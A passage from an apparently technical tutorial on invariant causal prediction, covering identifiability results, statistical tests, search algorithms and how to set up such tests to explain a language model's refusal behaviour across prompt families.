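| X₃ held at 0 | ε₂ | 0 | ε₂ + ε_Y |

In the ordinary data, X₂ raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through X₃, so its net effect is zero. Holding X₂ at 0 therefore makes no difference to Y. Holding X₃ at 0 replaces ε₃ with ε₂ in Y, but the two have the same distribution. The distribution of Y is therefore identical in all three environments, and the empty set passes. This makes the intersection of the passing sets empty, although both X₂ and X₃ are direct causes of Y.

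This balance is easy to disturb. If the third environment held X₃ at 1, the mean of Y would rise from 0 to 1 and the empty set would fail. Peters and colleagues call such cases non-generic because they depend on exact equalities between coefficients or distributions. Approximate cancellation is a more practical concern. One prompt family might contain more harmful requests than another but also more reassuring context, so the two would have nearly the same refusal rate. An investigator who looked only at the overall rates might conclude there was nothing to explain.

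### What can be identified

The set of direct causes passes the test, so any variable that appears in every passing set is a direct cause. The intersection of the passing sets may still omit some direct causes, or be empty.

Adding an environment can remove sets from the list of those that pass but never add any, because a set that passes in five environments also passes in any three of them. The intersection of the remaining sets therefore stays the same or grows. In the graph E → A → P → Y, the intersection is empty because {A} and {P} both pass and share no variables. Adding a family that acts directly on P eliminates {A} and leaves {P} and {A, P}, whose intersection is {P}. Merging families into one large environment has the opposite effect, although it leaves more data for each comparison.

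Mogensen and colleagues worked out exactly which direct causes the intersection contains when the distribution is faithful, there are no hidden common causes and the environment does not act on Y directly. Write PA for the direct causes of a variable or set of variables, CH for the direct effects of a variable, and AN for all its causes, direct or indirect. The intersection is

PA(Y) ∩ [CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E))].

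In other words, it contains a direct cause of Y if the environment acts on that cause directly, or if that cause also directly affects some other cause of Y on which the environment acts. The second possibility arises from a collider. Suppose tone affects both judgement and refusal, this time with tone measured, and the environment acts on the judgement:

E → judgement ← tone → refusal, with judgement → refusal.

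Conditioning on judgement alone opens the path through tone, so every set that passes must contain both judgement and tone. The procedure therefore identifies tone as a cause, even though the environment never changes it.

When the intersection is empty, Mogensen and colleagues propose taking the union of all minimal invariant sets, which are sets that pass the test but fail if any member is removed. In the graph E → A → P → Y, the minimal sets are {A} and {P}, so the union is {A, P}. The union passes the test and contains only causes of Y, though some may be indirect. It also depends more than the intersection does on the test rejecting sets that should fail, because wrongly accepting one set can add a false cause to the union but may only shrink the intersection.

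Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the intersection recovers every direct cause. Their theorems apply to linear models with Gaussian noise and assume some non-experimental data to compare with the experiments. In the first theorem, any one of three designs is enough.

- For each variable other than Y, one experiment sets that variable alone to a fixed value different from its ordinary mean.
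- For each variable other than Y, one experiment disturbs the noise of that variable alone, for example by changing its variance.
- A single experiment disturbs the noise of all these variables at once, multiplying the noise of each by its own independent random factor. The factors must vary continuously.

The proof for the first two designs starts by supposing that a set passes although it omits a direct cause. The prediction from that set differs from the true equation for Y, so its errors contain a leftover multiple of at least one variable. Among the variables with a leftover multiple, at least one has no effect on the others. The experiment on that variable changes its contribution to the errors without changing the other contributions. The distribution of the errors therefore changes and the set fails, which contradicts the supposition.

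The second theorem requires only one experiment. Its target must be a direct cause of Y that affects no other direct cause, and every other direct cause must affect the target directly. The experiment must set the target to a value other than its ordinary mean, or change the mean or variance of its noise. The intersection then recovers all the direct causes, unless the coefficients take coincidental values, which has probability zero. The tone example has this structure, with judgement as the target. Peters and colleagues also note that intervening on an effect of Y can only rule out that effect, and that intervening on a variable unrelated to the rest contributes nothing.

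*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) and *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) show that, under stronger assumptions, data from a base environment and two others can determine the entire causal graph, however many variables it has. The relationships may be non-linear, but every equation must stay fixed while the noise distributions change, and the noise must be recoverable from the variables. Invariant causal prediction requires only the equation for Y to stay fixed. The stronger result would not apply to the refusal example, because seeing that a model refused does not reveal the exact value of V.

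### The smallest invariant set

According to Patel, when the environments are as informative as possible, a set passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects. The direct causes are then the unique smallest invariant set and the intersection of all the invariant sets. This result requires the equation for Y to stay the same in every environment and the differences between environments to meet two conditions.

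The first condition, descendant activation, requires every set that contains an effect of Y to fail, meaning that at least two environments give different distributions of Y given that set. In the complaint example, the condition holds when users in family B are more patient, but not when both groups complain at the same rates. Then {Z, D} also passes, although {Z} is still the smallest passing set. An exact copy is a bigger problem because {D} and {Z} are then both smallest passing sets.

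The second condition, parent activation, requires every set that omits at least one direct cause to fail in the same way. This condition does not hold in the graph E → A → P → Y, because {A} passes even though it omits P. The environment shifts the distribution of P, the direct cause, but only through A. The environments must therefore vary each direct cause in a way that the other candidates cannot account for.

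Parent activation can also fail because Y stops responding. In Patel's example, the mechanism saturates: a large shift in one cause pushes Y to its limit, and changes in the other causes then have no effect. Similarly, if every request in two families were so plainly harmful that the model always refused, a difference in tone between the families would not affect the refusal rate. In simulations, Patel gradually removed the differences that parent activation needs. The overlap between the reported intersection and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The procedure usually returned almost no variables, which is safer than returning the wrong ones.

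The theorem's two conditions nearly restate its conclusion. The first is that sets containing effects of Y fail, and the second is that sets missing a direct cause fail. Patel acknowledges that the conditions do not follow from simpler facts about the graph. They are useful for diagnosis because each corresponds to a different fault in the choice of environments. If sets containing effects of Y keep passing, the investigator needs environments that disturb those effects. If sets missing a direct cause keep passing, the environments need to disturb the causes more independently of one another.

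*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states similar requirements. Omitting a true predictor must break invariance, and so must adding a spurious one. The third condition is that in sets that do both, the spurious predictors must not compensate exactly for the missing ones.

### Prediction when someone can respond

The best invariant set for prediction may be larger than the set of direct causes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies a game in which one player publishes a rule for predicting Y and a second player then changes some of the variables in the rule. For example, an insurer might predict claims from a car's colour and safety features. Customers who want a lower premium can install more safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose a different colour, which does not.

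A rule based only on the direct causes of Y gives customers no reason to change the colour, but it ignores information from effects of Y that the second player cannot influence. The stable blanket adds these effects and their other direct causes to the direct causes of Y. It leaves out the effects of Y that the second player can influence, and everything downstream of them. In the graph E → Z → Y → D, the stable blanket is {Z, D}.

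Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes in every environment the second player could create. This doesn't guarantee that it does at least as well in the game, because the second player may respond differently to the two rules. The guarantee does hold if the second player wants to make the predictions as wrong as possible, or to push the average prediction up or down while incurring some penalty. For other aims, the direct causes can do better.

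Kühne and colleagues also tested the idea on a physical device with a coloured light source and three pairs of light sensors. They derived Y from one sensor in the first pair and let the second player interfere with the third pair. Using data from three environments and no causal graph, their method selected the settings of the light source together with the second pair of sensors. No other choice of variables gave lower errors, except under the weakest interference. The second pair probably does not cause Y. They suspect that something unmeasured, such as background light, affects all the sensors. The passing set that predicts best can therefore include variables that are not causes.

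A variable that fails the test can still be useful for prediction. In another of their examples, Y is the result of a fair coin toss, and X₂ depends on Y in a way that the environment can change. X₁ equals Y when X₂ = 0, but differs from Y with a small probability p when X₂ = 1. The stable blanket is empty, so the prediction based on it is always one half, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If p is 0.1, a rule based on X₁ can keep the error at or below 0.09 in every environment, even though the relationship between X₁ and Y varies.

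### Interpreting a result

The table lists the structures compatible with each result, assuming unlimited data and at least two environments with data at the same values of the candidates. Z is the proposed cause and D is any other candidate.

| Result of the test | Compatible causal structures |
|---|---|
| The empty set passes | The environments do not affect Y, or their effects on Y cancel |
| The empty set fails and {Z} passes | Z is a direct cause; Z is an upstream cause that carries all of the environment's influence; Z is a perfect proxy for such a cause; Z is an exact copy of Y |
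| {Z} and {D} both pass, and the empty set fails | One is upstream of the other; one is a perfect proxy for the other; one is an exact copy of Y |
| {Z} and {Z, D} pass, and {D} fails | D is irrelevant; D is a cause that does not carry all of the environment's influence; D is an effect of Y that the environment leaves alone |
| {Z} passes and {Z, D} fails | D is an effect of Y that the environment changes; D is a collider between the environment and a hidden cause of Y |
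| {Z} and {D} fail, and {Z, D} passes | Z and D are both direct causes; each carries part of the environment's influence; one is a common cause of the other and Y |
| Every passing set contains Z | Z is a direct cause; Z is an indirect cause and a hidden common cause makes the direct one fail; Z is an exact copy of Y and the environment acts on Y directly |
| No set passes | The environment acts on Y directly; a hidden common cause interferes; the list omits a cause that the environment affects; the readings of the true cause contain errors; selection of the data depended on Y |

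## Running the test on data

In a finite sample, even the true causes of a behaviour will seem to act slightly differently in different environments by chance. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) therefore uses a statistical test to decide whether a difference is too large to attribute to chance. How reliable its answer is depends on how often the test mistakes chance variation for a real difference or misses a real one.

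### The procedure and its guarantee

An investigator starts with the behaviour Y, a list of candidate variables, an environment label for every case and a significance level α, typically 0.05. The procedure from Peters and colleagues then has three steps.

1. Test every set of candidates, including the empty set, for the invariance condition. The test must reject a set that truly satisfies the condition with probability at most α.
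2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that appear in all the kept sets, or no variables if the test rejected every set.

Let S* be the set of direct causes of Y and Ŝ the reported set. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α,

which means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the procedure reports no false cause. The proof is short. The direct causes satisfy the invariance condition if no environment changes the equation for Y and no hidden common cause interferes, so the test keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection cannot contain a variable that S* lacks.

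With ten candidate variables, the procedure runs 1,024 tests, and some will probably give the wrong result. It needs no correction for the number of tests, because only the test of S* has to be correct. As long as S* is kept, wrongly keeping another set can only remove variables from the answer, and wrongly rejecting one can only add variables that belong to S*.

In a linear model, a similar argument gives confidence intervals for the size of each effect. Each kept set gives an interval for every coefficient, which is zero for a variable outside the set. For each coefficient, the union of these intervals contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α and the interval from S* misses the true value with probability at most α.

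This caution often makes the answer empty. As in the earlier examples, this happens whenever the test keeps the empty set or two sets with no variable in common. Small samples make this likely, because a weak test keeps many sets that it should reject. Patel simulated 1,000 candidates, four of them direct causes, and narrowed them to ten before testing. At a sample size of 500, the test kept on average 25 of the 210 sets of four variables and 0.8 of the ten single variables, and the intersection was empty. At 2,000, it kept 4 of the sets of four and no single variable, and the intersection began to recover true causes.

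Even when the intersection of the sets that pass is empty, those sets can still provide information about the causes. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) studied national fertility rates with continents as the environments. Three sets passed. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant mortality rate together with various economic and social measures. No variable appeared in all three, but every set contained one of the two mortality rates. Heinze-Deml et al. call such a pair a defining set, meaning that it shares at least one variable with every set that passed and no smaller part of it does. With probability at least 1 − α, a defining set contains at least one direct cause, although the data cannot show which member it is.

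### Two tests for linear relationships

The procedure leaves the choice of test open. Peters and colleagues propose two for linear models with normally distributed noise.

The regression-coefficient test checks whether a line fitted elsewhere predicts Y correctly in each environment. For a set S and an environment e, it fits Y to S by least squares using all the other environments, then predicts Y for the nₑ cases in e. Let D be the list of prediction errors. If S is invariant, then

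DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂²nₑ)

follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Here n₋ₑ is the number of cases in the other environments, |S| is the number of variables in S, and σ̂² is the error variance estimated from those other environments. The matrix Σ allows for the noise in the new cases and for the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. The test rejects S if the p-value in any environment falls below α divided by the number of environments. Inverting Σ is slow when nₑ is large, so Peters and colleagues sometimes use a random subsample of the cases.

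The residual test is faster because it fits a single line to all the data. It then takes the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y) and compares those in each environment with those in the rest. A t-test compares their means and an F-test compares their variances, with corrections for the number of comparisons. This version is approximate because it doesn't account for the sampling error in the fitted line.

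For a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, a logistic regression can replace the line, and the test compares mean residuals. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests per family, predicting refusal from alarming words gives a probability of 75.5% for requests with such a word and 18.9% for those without. The model refuses 12 percentage points more often than predicted in family A and 12 points less often in family B, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Predicting refusal from the judgement of harm leaves a mean residual of zero in both families.

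### A linear example

Suppose that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + N₁

X₂ = Y + N₂

The noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and nothing else changes.

A regression of Y on X₁ has slope 1 and error variance 1 in both environments, because it recovers the equation for Y. A regression on X₂ alone has slope

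Cov(Y, X₂) / Var(X₂) = Var(Y) / [Var(Y) + 1].

Since the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, this slope moves from 2/3 to 5/6, and {X₂} fails.

With both variables, we know X₁ and also the difference X₂ − X₁, which equals N₁ + N₂. The two noise terms have the same variance, so the best estimate of N₁ is half of this sum. The best prediction of Y is therefore

X₁ + (X₂ − X₁)/2 = X₁/2 + X₂/2,

with error variance 1/2. None of this depends on the variance of X₁, so {X₁, X₂} passes.

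| Set | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Variance of Y = 2 | Variance of Y = 5 | Fails |
| {X₁} | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Slope 1, error variance 1 | Passes |
| {X₂} | Slope 2/3, error variance 2/3 | Slope 5/6, error variance 5/6 | Fails |
| {X₁, X₂} | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error variance 1/2 | Passes |

The intersection of the two passing sets is {X₁}, so the procedure finds the true cause. The size of its effect remains uncertain even with unlimited data, because the coefficient of X₁ is 1 in one passing set and 1/2 in the other, and the confidence interval would cover both values.

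The table is for a test that detects every difference. Suppose we have 100 cases from each environment and use the residual test on {X₂}. The line fitted to the pooled data has slope 7/9, and the residual variance around it is 0.70 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second. An F-test at the 5% level would detect this difference about 16% of the time. The rest of the time, the procedure would keep both {X₁} and {X₂} and report no cause, because the two sets share no variable. With 1,000 cases per environment, the test would detect the difference about 86% of the time.

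*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives a case in which the residual test misses a change at any sample size. Y is again X₁ plus noise, but X₂ is now X₁ + U, a noisy reading of the cause. Between the two environments, the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4 while that of U falls from 4 to 1, so the slope on X₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal numbers of cases, however, the pooled slope is 0.5 and the residual is (X₁ − U)/2 plus noise, which has the same distribution in both environments. The test therefore keeps {X₂}, and the intersection is empty. Comparing the slopes directly avoids this problem. It is also more sensitive in the previous example, where it would detect the change in slope about 79% of the time with 100 cases per environment.

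### Results on simulated and real data

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods on 1,000 data sets from each of 100 randomly generated linear models. At a level of 0.05, ICP's rate of false selections stayed at or below 5%, as the theorem guarantees. The rates for the other methods all reached 40% or more. These methods included ordinary regression, two methods that search for the best-fitting causal graph, and LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from noise that is not normally distributed.

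However, LiNGAM was best at recovering exactly the right set of causes in 54 of the 100 models, while ICP was best in 23. ICP's advantage is therefore the reliability of its positive findings, not their number.

The yeast study described earlier also allowed a check against real experiments. Its data include the activity of 6,170 genes in two environments: 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues divided the deleted genes into three groups, and when they tested genes from one group as possible causes, they used only the strains from the other two. They then checked each prediction against the strains they had set aside, and counted it as correct if deleting the supposed cause moved the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its ordinary range. Random guesses meet this standard 9.2% of the time.

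The residual test produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that the experiments could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts. Of the eight strongest pairs from each of four other approaches, only one or two were correct. Peters and colleagues normally discarded a target gene unless at least one set of candidates fitted it well. With a looser requirement, 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

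Two errors in eight would also be unlikely if the method's assumptions held, because Peters and colleagues had set the significance level to keep the chance of even one false pair to at most 1%. They suggest several explanations, including nonlinear relationships, hidden common causes and deletions with side effects. Some of the apparent errors may also be real effects that a single measurement failed to show. The method found only eight pairs from more than 6,000 genes.

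An investigator can also apply the method to data that were not collected under different conditions, by splitting them on a variable that is not an effect of Y. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American pupils to study what causes someone to get a university degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 attributes, 1,565 passed, and only two attributes had an interval that excluded zero. Pupils with higher test scores were more likely to get a degree, and those whose fathers had no degree were less likely. The analysis assumes that distance does not directly influence graduation. That assumption may be wrong, because pupils near a college can save money by living at home.

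### Nonlinear relationships

A linear test can break the guarantee when the true relationship is curved. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which the procedure names an effect of Y as a cause:

Y = X₁ + X₁²/2 + N₁

X₂ = X₁²/2 − X₁ + Y + N₂

The environment shifts X₁, and the noise terms are normal with equal variances. {X₁} is the true set of causes, but it fails a linear test because a straight line cannot fit the curve. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + N₁ + N₂, so the best estimate of N₁ is (X₂ − X₁²)/2. Adding this to X₁ + X₁²/2 cancels the squared terms and leaves X₁ + X₂/2, which is linear. {X₁, X₂} therefore passes, and no other set does. The example needs finely tuned equations, but it shows that the guarantee can fail when the test's assumptions are false.

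The obvious remedy is to replace the line with a more flexible model. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six kinds of test that do this, each of which can miss some changes between environments. One predicts Y with and without the environment label and checks whether the label improves predictions on new cases. It cannot detect an environment that changes only how widely Y varies around its average. A flexible version of the residual test can, but it assumes that the noise is equally large at every value of the candidates and may reject the true causes if it isn't. Another test estimates quantiles of Y, such as the value that Y exceeds 10% of the time, and checks whether Y exceeds them equally often in every environment. This avoids both problems, though changes that balance exactly could still go undetected.

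In simulations, all six tests kept the rate of false selections close to 5% or below. How well they found causes depended mainly on the target. The overlap between reported and true causes reached about a third of a perfect match for a target with one cause, but about a tenth for a target with three. The flexible residual test was at or near the best throughout.

Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 reduced the overlap for the target with one cause. A flexible model always has a small fitting error, and a larger sample makes that error statistically significant, so the test begins to reject the true set. False selections did not rise, because when the test rejected the true set, it often rejected all the other sets too, or kept one that made the intersection empty. A low rate of false selections is therefore weak evidence that the underlying test is accurate.

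Heinze-Deml and colleagues also used the fertility data to predict changes on a continent they had left out of the analysis. Their intervals, which should have contained the true change at least 80% of the time, did so 88% of the time. Intervals from a standard machine-learning model that used every variable, whether causal or not, contained it 61% of the time.

### Conditional mutual information and the limits of testing

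When all the variables fall into a few classes, no model of Y is necessary. Conditional mutual information, which studies of language models' beliefs also use, measures how much the environment reveals about the behaviour once the candidate is known:

I(Y; E | Z) = Σ P(y, e, z) log₂ [P(y, e | z) / (P(y | z) P(e | z))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero exactly when the invariance condition holds. In the example of the two prompt families, the family label carries 0.173 bits of information about refusal. Conditioning on alarming words leaves 0.071 bits, or about 41% of the original amount, and conditioning on the judgement of harm leaves none.

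An estimate from a sample is almost always above zero, even if the true value is zero. To allow for this, an investigator can shuffle the environment labels among cases with the same value of Z and recalculate the estimate many times. If the condition holds, the shuffled labels are as plausible as the real ones, so the real estimate should not be unusually large compared with the recalculated ones. For a predicate, this test has the correct error rate whatever the distribution of the data.

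A continuous candidate is much harder to handle, because no two cases have exactly the same value. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that no test works in general for such a candidate. If a test rejects at most a share α of the time for every distribution that satisfies the condition, it also rejects at most a share α of the time when the condition fails, so it is no better than rejecting at random.

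To see why, suppose Y depends on E given Z in some data, and Z is then altered very slightly so that its hundredth decimal place records the environment E. The altered Z determines E exactly, so E adds no information about Y once the altered Z is known, and the condition holds. But no realistic sample could distinguish the altered data from the original, so a test that rarely rejects the condition on the altered data must also rarely reject it on the original. Practical tests avoid this problem by assuming that Y and E vary smoothly with Z, and they can give wrong results when that assumption is false.

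The generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters introduced alongside their proof, is a test that relies on such an assumption. It predicts both Y and the environment label from Z, then multiplies the two residuals for each case. If the condition holds, the average product should be close to zero. For the test to be valid, the product of the errors in the two predictions must shrink faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The test can miss a dependence if the products of the residuals are positive at some values of Z and negative at others.

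Patel measured how often several test designs wrongly rejected the true direct causes, using simulated data with ten candidates, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. Each test should have wrongly rejected them 5% of the time. The columns for wrong rejections are for data with linear relationships. The last column shows how often each test correctly rejected a set containing the true causes and an effect of Y.

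| Design | Wrong rejections of the true causes | Correct rejections when an effect of Y is added |
|---|---|---|
| Compare residuals among cases with similar predicted values of Y | 0.493 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Flexible model, comparing residuals among cases with similar candidates | 0.067 | 0.280 |

The design in the top row goes wrong because two cases can have the same predicted value of Y but very different values of the candidates. If the candidates' values differ between environments, they still differ within each group, and any error in the model then looks like an effect of the environment.

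Patel attributes the failure of the generalised covariance measure to a lack of overlap. The environments differed so strongly that the candidates almost determined which environment a case came from, and predicting the label accurately enough was very difficult. This cannot be the whole explanation, because weakening the regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted model smooth, lowered the rate of wrong rejections from 1.000 to 0.133. Still, strong differences between environments make the invariance condition harder to test as well as more informative.

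The design that Patel adopted has a nearly correct error rate, but it usually fails to detect when a set includes an effect of Y. The test also still sometimes rejects the true set, which weakens the guarantee. In the simulations with 1,000 candidates and a sample size of 1,000, these rejections left an average of 0.38 false causes in the intersection.

### Tests for generated text

The problem with continuous candidates is extreme for text, because two long texts are almost never identical. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model's summary of a parliamentary speech contains information about the speaker's party that the speech does not. If it does not, the summary is independent of the party given the speech. Independence could fail even though the model sees only the speech.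 For example, if the training data included other speeches by the same politician, the model might frame the summary in a way that reflects the politician's party.

The method converts the speech and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and applies an existing test to those numbers. Losing information from the summary's embedding mainly makes the test less sensitive, but losing information from the speech's embedding may lead the test to reject a true hypothesis. For example, suppose a speech contains a party slogan that its embedding fails to record, and the summary repeats the slogan. The summary then seems to add information about the party, although the slogan came from the speech.

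Simnacher and colleagues prove that the test remains valid if the speech's embedding keeps everything the speech reveals about either the party or the summary's embedding. In simulations based on real speeches and summaries, embeddings that met this requirement gave correct error rates. With embeddings that did not, the excess of false rejections ranged from negligible to severe. In the worst cases it grew steeply with the sample size, because the lost information looks like a real effect.

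The researchers applied the method to speeches from the German parliament and found that summaries by two language models contained additional information about both the speaker's party and gender. The result held for every combination of embeddings they tried, so a gap in one particular embedding is unlikely to explain it, although a gap shared by all of them could.

### Why "not rejected" is weak evidence

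ICP keeps a set when the test fails to reject it, either because the set is invariant or because the sample is too small to show that it isn't. The coverage theorem allows for this, since keeping too many sets can only make the answer smaller. But an investigator with one named candidate, such as the judgement of harm, usually wants to claim that it passes, and a failure to reject is not enough to support that claim.

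In the refusal example, the model refuses 720 of 800 harmful requests in family A and 180 of 200 in family B, so the observed difference in refusal rate is zero. The 90% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. With a tenth of the data, 72 refusals out of 80 and 18 out of 20, the observed difference is still zero and a standard test gives the same p-value. But the interval now runs from −12 to +12 points, so the test could easily have missed a substantial dependence on the family.

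Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin until the data show otherwise. The investigator sets the margin at the largest difference that would be too small to matter. To test at the 5% level, the investigator checks that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the larger sample supports the claim that the refusal rate among harmful requests is practically the same in both families, and the smaller one does not. The investigator must also run the test on harmless requests.

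A margin also helps with very large samples, where a standard test may reject a good candidate over a difference of half a point. Reporting the size of the remaining difference serves the same purpose. A candidate that reduces a gap from 48 points to 2 has explained most of the effect, even if the 2 points are statistically significant.

Equivalence tests cannot simply replace the ordinary tests within ICP. With little data, an equivalence test would discard the true set of causes for lack of evidence, and ICP's guarantee depends on keeping that set.

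Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, use a margin for a related purpose. Their model gives each candidate a separate coefficient in each environment and assumes that these coefficients vary around a common average. A candidate counts as invariant if the 95% interval for its effect lies outside a small margin around zero and its pooling factor is near 1. The pooling factor measures how closely the coefficients agree across environments.

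Both checks have weaknesses. Madaleno and colleagues set the region around zero at a tenth of the estimate's standard deviation on either side. A 95% interval is normally almost four standard deviations wide, so it could never fit inside, and the rule could never show that an effect is negligible. The margin should instead depend on how large an effect would have to be to matter. The pooling factor has the same problem as a failure to reject, since it is also close to 1 when the data are too uninformative to show how the coefficients differ. Madaleno and colleagues prove that it separates equal coefficients from unequal ones when data are unlimited. But in the linear example above, the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are both 1/2 in both environments, so X₂ would pass both checks although it is an effect of Y.

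### Searching many sets

The number of sets doubles with each new candidate, so ten candidates give about a thousand sets and thirty give more than a billion. The search can sometimes stop early, because the answer is certain to be empty once the test has kept the empty set or two sets with nothing in common. Finding a cause requires testing every set.

Peters and colleagues reduce the work by limiting the size of the sets and by first selecting the most promising candidates with ordinary regression methods. In the yeast study, for each target gene, they chose ten candidates and tested sets of at most three, which left 176 sets. If the selection step misses a true cause with probability at most α, the overall guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

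Wu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision about each set with a probability. Starting from a prior probability P(S) for each set, they calculate

P(S | data) ∝ P(S) × ∏ g(y | S) / pₑ(y | S),

where the product runs over all cases. The numerator, g, is a prediction fitted to all environments together, and pₑ is one fitted only to the environment that the case came from. If S is invariant, the two agree and the ratios are close to 1. If it is not, the pooled prediction fits less well and the probability of S falls. In the linear example, 100 cases from each environment would typically reduce the odds of {X₂} relative to {X₁} by a factor of about 70. The residual test would usually have kept {X₂} with the same data.

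However, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both have ratios close to 1, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Wu and colleagues' proof that the method finds the right set assumes that only one set is invariant, an assumption ICP does not need. Their exact calculation also covers every set. A faster approximation instead estimates one probability for each variable. They ran it on the yeast data with all 6,169 candidate genes and no preliminary selection, and it was the most accurate of the methods they compared.

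Zhang and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. For each set, they add up the squared differences between environments in the regression coefficients and in the error variance to get a score. An invariant set has a score of zero. To decide whether a variable is a cause, they look for the lowest score among the sets that omit it. If that score is clearly above zero, every invariant set must include the variable, so it belongs to the intersection of those sets. They use a form of resampling to judge how large a score could arise by chance.

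In the linear example, the sets without X₁ are the empty set, which scores 9, and {X₂}, which scores (1/6)² + (1/6)², or about 0.06. Neither score is zero, so X₁ is a cause. The sets without X₂ include {X₁}, which scores zero, so the test does not show whether X₂ is a cause.

In this form, standard software for mixed-integer programming, which handles problems with some yes-or-no variables, can find the lowest score without trying every set. It first lets each variable be partly included, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the score. If the limit for a group of sets is higher than the best score found so far, the software can discard the whole group. If the software stops early, the limit still shows how far its answer might be from the best one. In the worst case, there can still be too many sets for the software to handle. Zhang and colleagues found that their test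 detected more true causes than ICP while still controlling false ones.

They propose a second method that aims to recover all the causes at once by minimising a combination of prediction error, the invariance score and the number of variables. This requires environments that differ enough to rule out the wrong sets. The environments in the linear example do not rule out {X₁, X₂}, which is just as invariant as {X₁} and has half the prediction error. The method would therefore select the effect along with the cause unless the penalty on extra variables is large.

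## Setting up the test for a neural model

A study of a language model usually starts with one named candidate variable, such as the model's judgement of harm, so there are few sets of variables to test. Defining and measuring the variables is the difficult part.

### Defining the behaviour

The investigator first decides which outputs count as the same behaviour. Sorting outputs only by whether they give a harmful answer puts refusals and failures in the same class. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, roughly speaking, the model sidestepped the request or could not carry it out in that language. An investigator who counted all of these as refusals would conclude that language affects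 refusal, when much of the difference was in competence.

Removing the failed answers introduces a different bias. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 harmless requests in every language and tries to answer the other 90, but half of those attempts fail in one language. Excluding the failures makes its refusal rate in that language 10 out of 55, or 18%, compared with 10% in the others. It is better to classify responses as "refuses" or "tries to comply", provided a judge can tell a failed attempt from a refusal.

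Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used a language model to judge refusals, and it agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 examples. Such errors do not break the invariance condition if they are equally common in every environment, because they act as extra noise in Y. Unequal errors can break it. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both family A and family B, but the judge misses one refusal in ten in B and none in A. The recorded refusal rate is then 90% in A and 81% in B, so the true cause fails the test. Investigators should therefore check the judge's accuracy in each environment separately.

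Researchers should also confirm that the behaviour differs between environments before they measure any candidate. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in five settings. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools changed the refusal rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and most of the changes were not significant. When the models had tools and an instruction to use them, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points. Supplying tools therefore creates a difference in refusal that a candidate could explain, which the system prompt alone hardly does.

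### Stating and measuring the predicate

Whether a request is harmful is a property of the input, and it needs a different measurement from whether the model internally classifies the request as harmful. The two are easy to confuse because they usually agree.

| Measurement | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human label of the request | A fact about the input | Gives no information about the model's internal state |
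| Judge model that reads the request | An estimate of the same fact | May make more errors in some environments than in others |
| The model's own statement | The model's reported judgement | May reflect the wording of the question or a habit of refusing |
| Probe, a classifier trained on activations | Information present inside the network | The network may not use that information |

The wording of the question can reduce the problem with the model's own statement. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This separates a judgement of harm, which favours "Certainly", from a habit of refusing, which favours "No". Asking in a separate conversation is also safer, because a model that has just refused may describe the request as harmful to be consistent.

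Aziz and colleagues used a simple kind of probe. They took the activations h(x) at the last symbol of a prompt x, in one layer of the network, and calculated a harmfulness score

s(x) = h(x) · v,

where v is the direction from the average activations of harmless prompts to the average activations of harmful ones. A high score shows that the activations resemble those of other harmful prompts. As Joshi and colleagues stress, accurate decoding of this kind shows that the information is there, not that the network computes with it.

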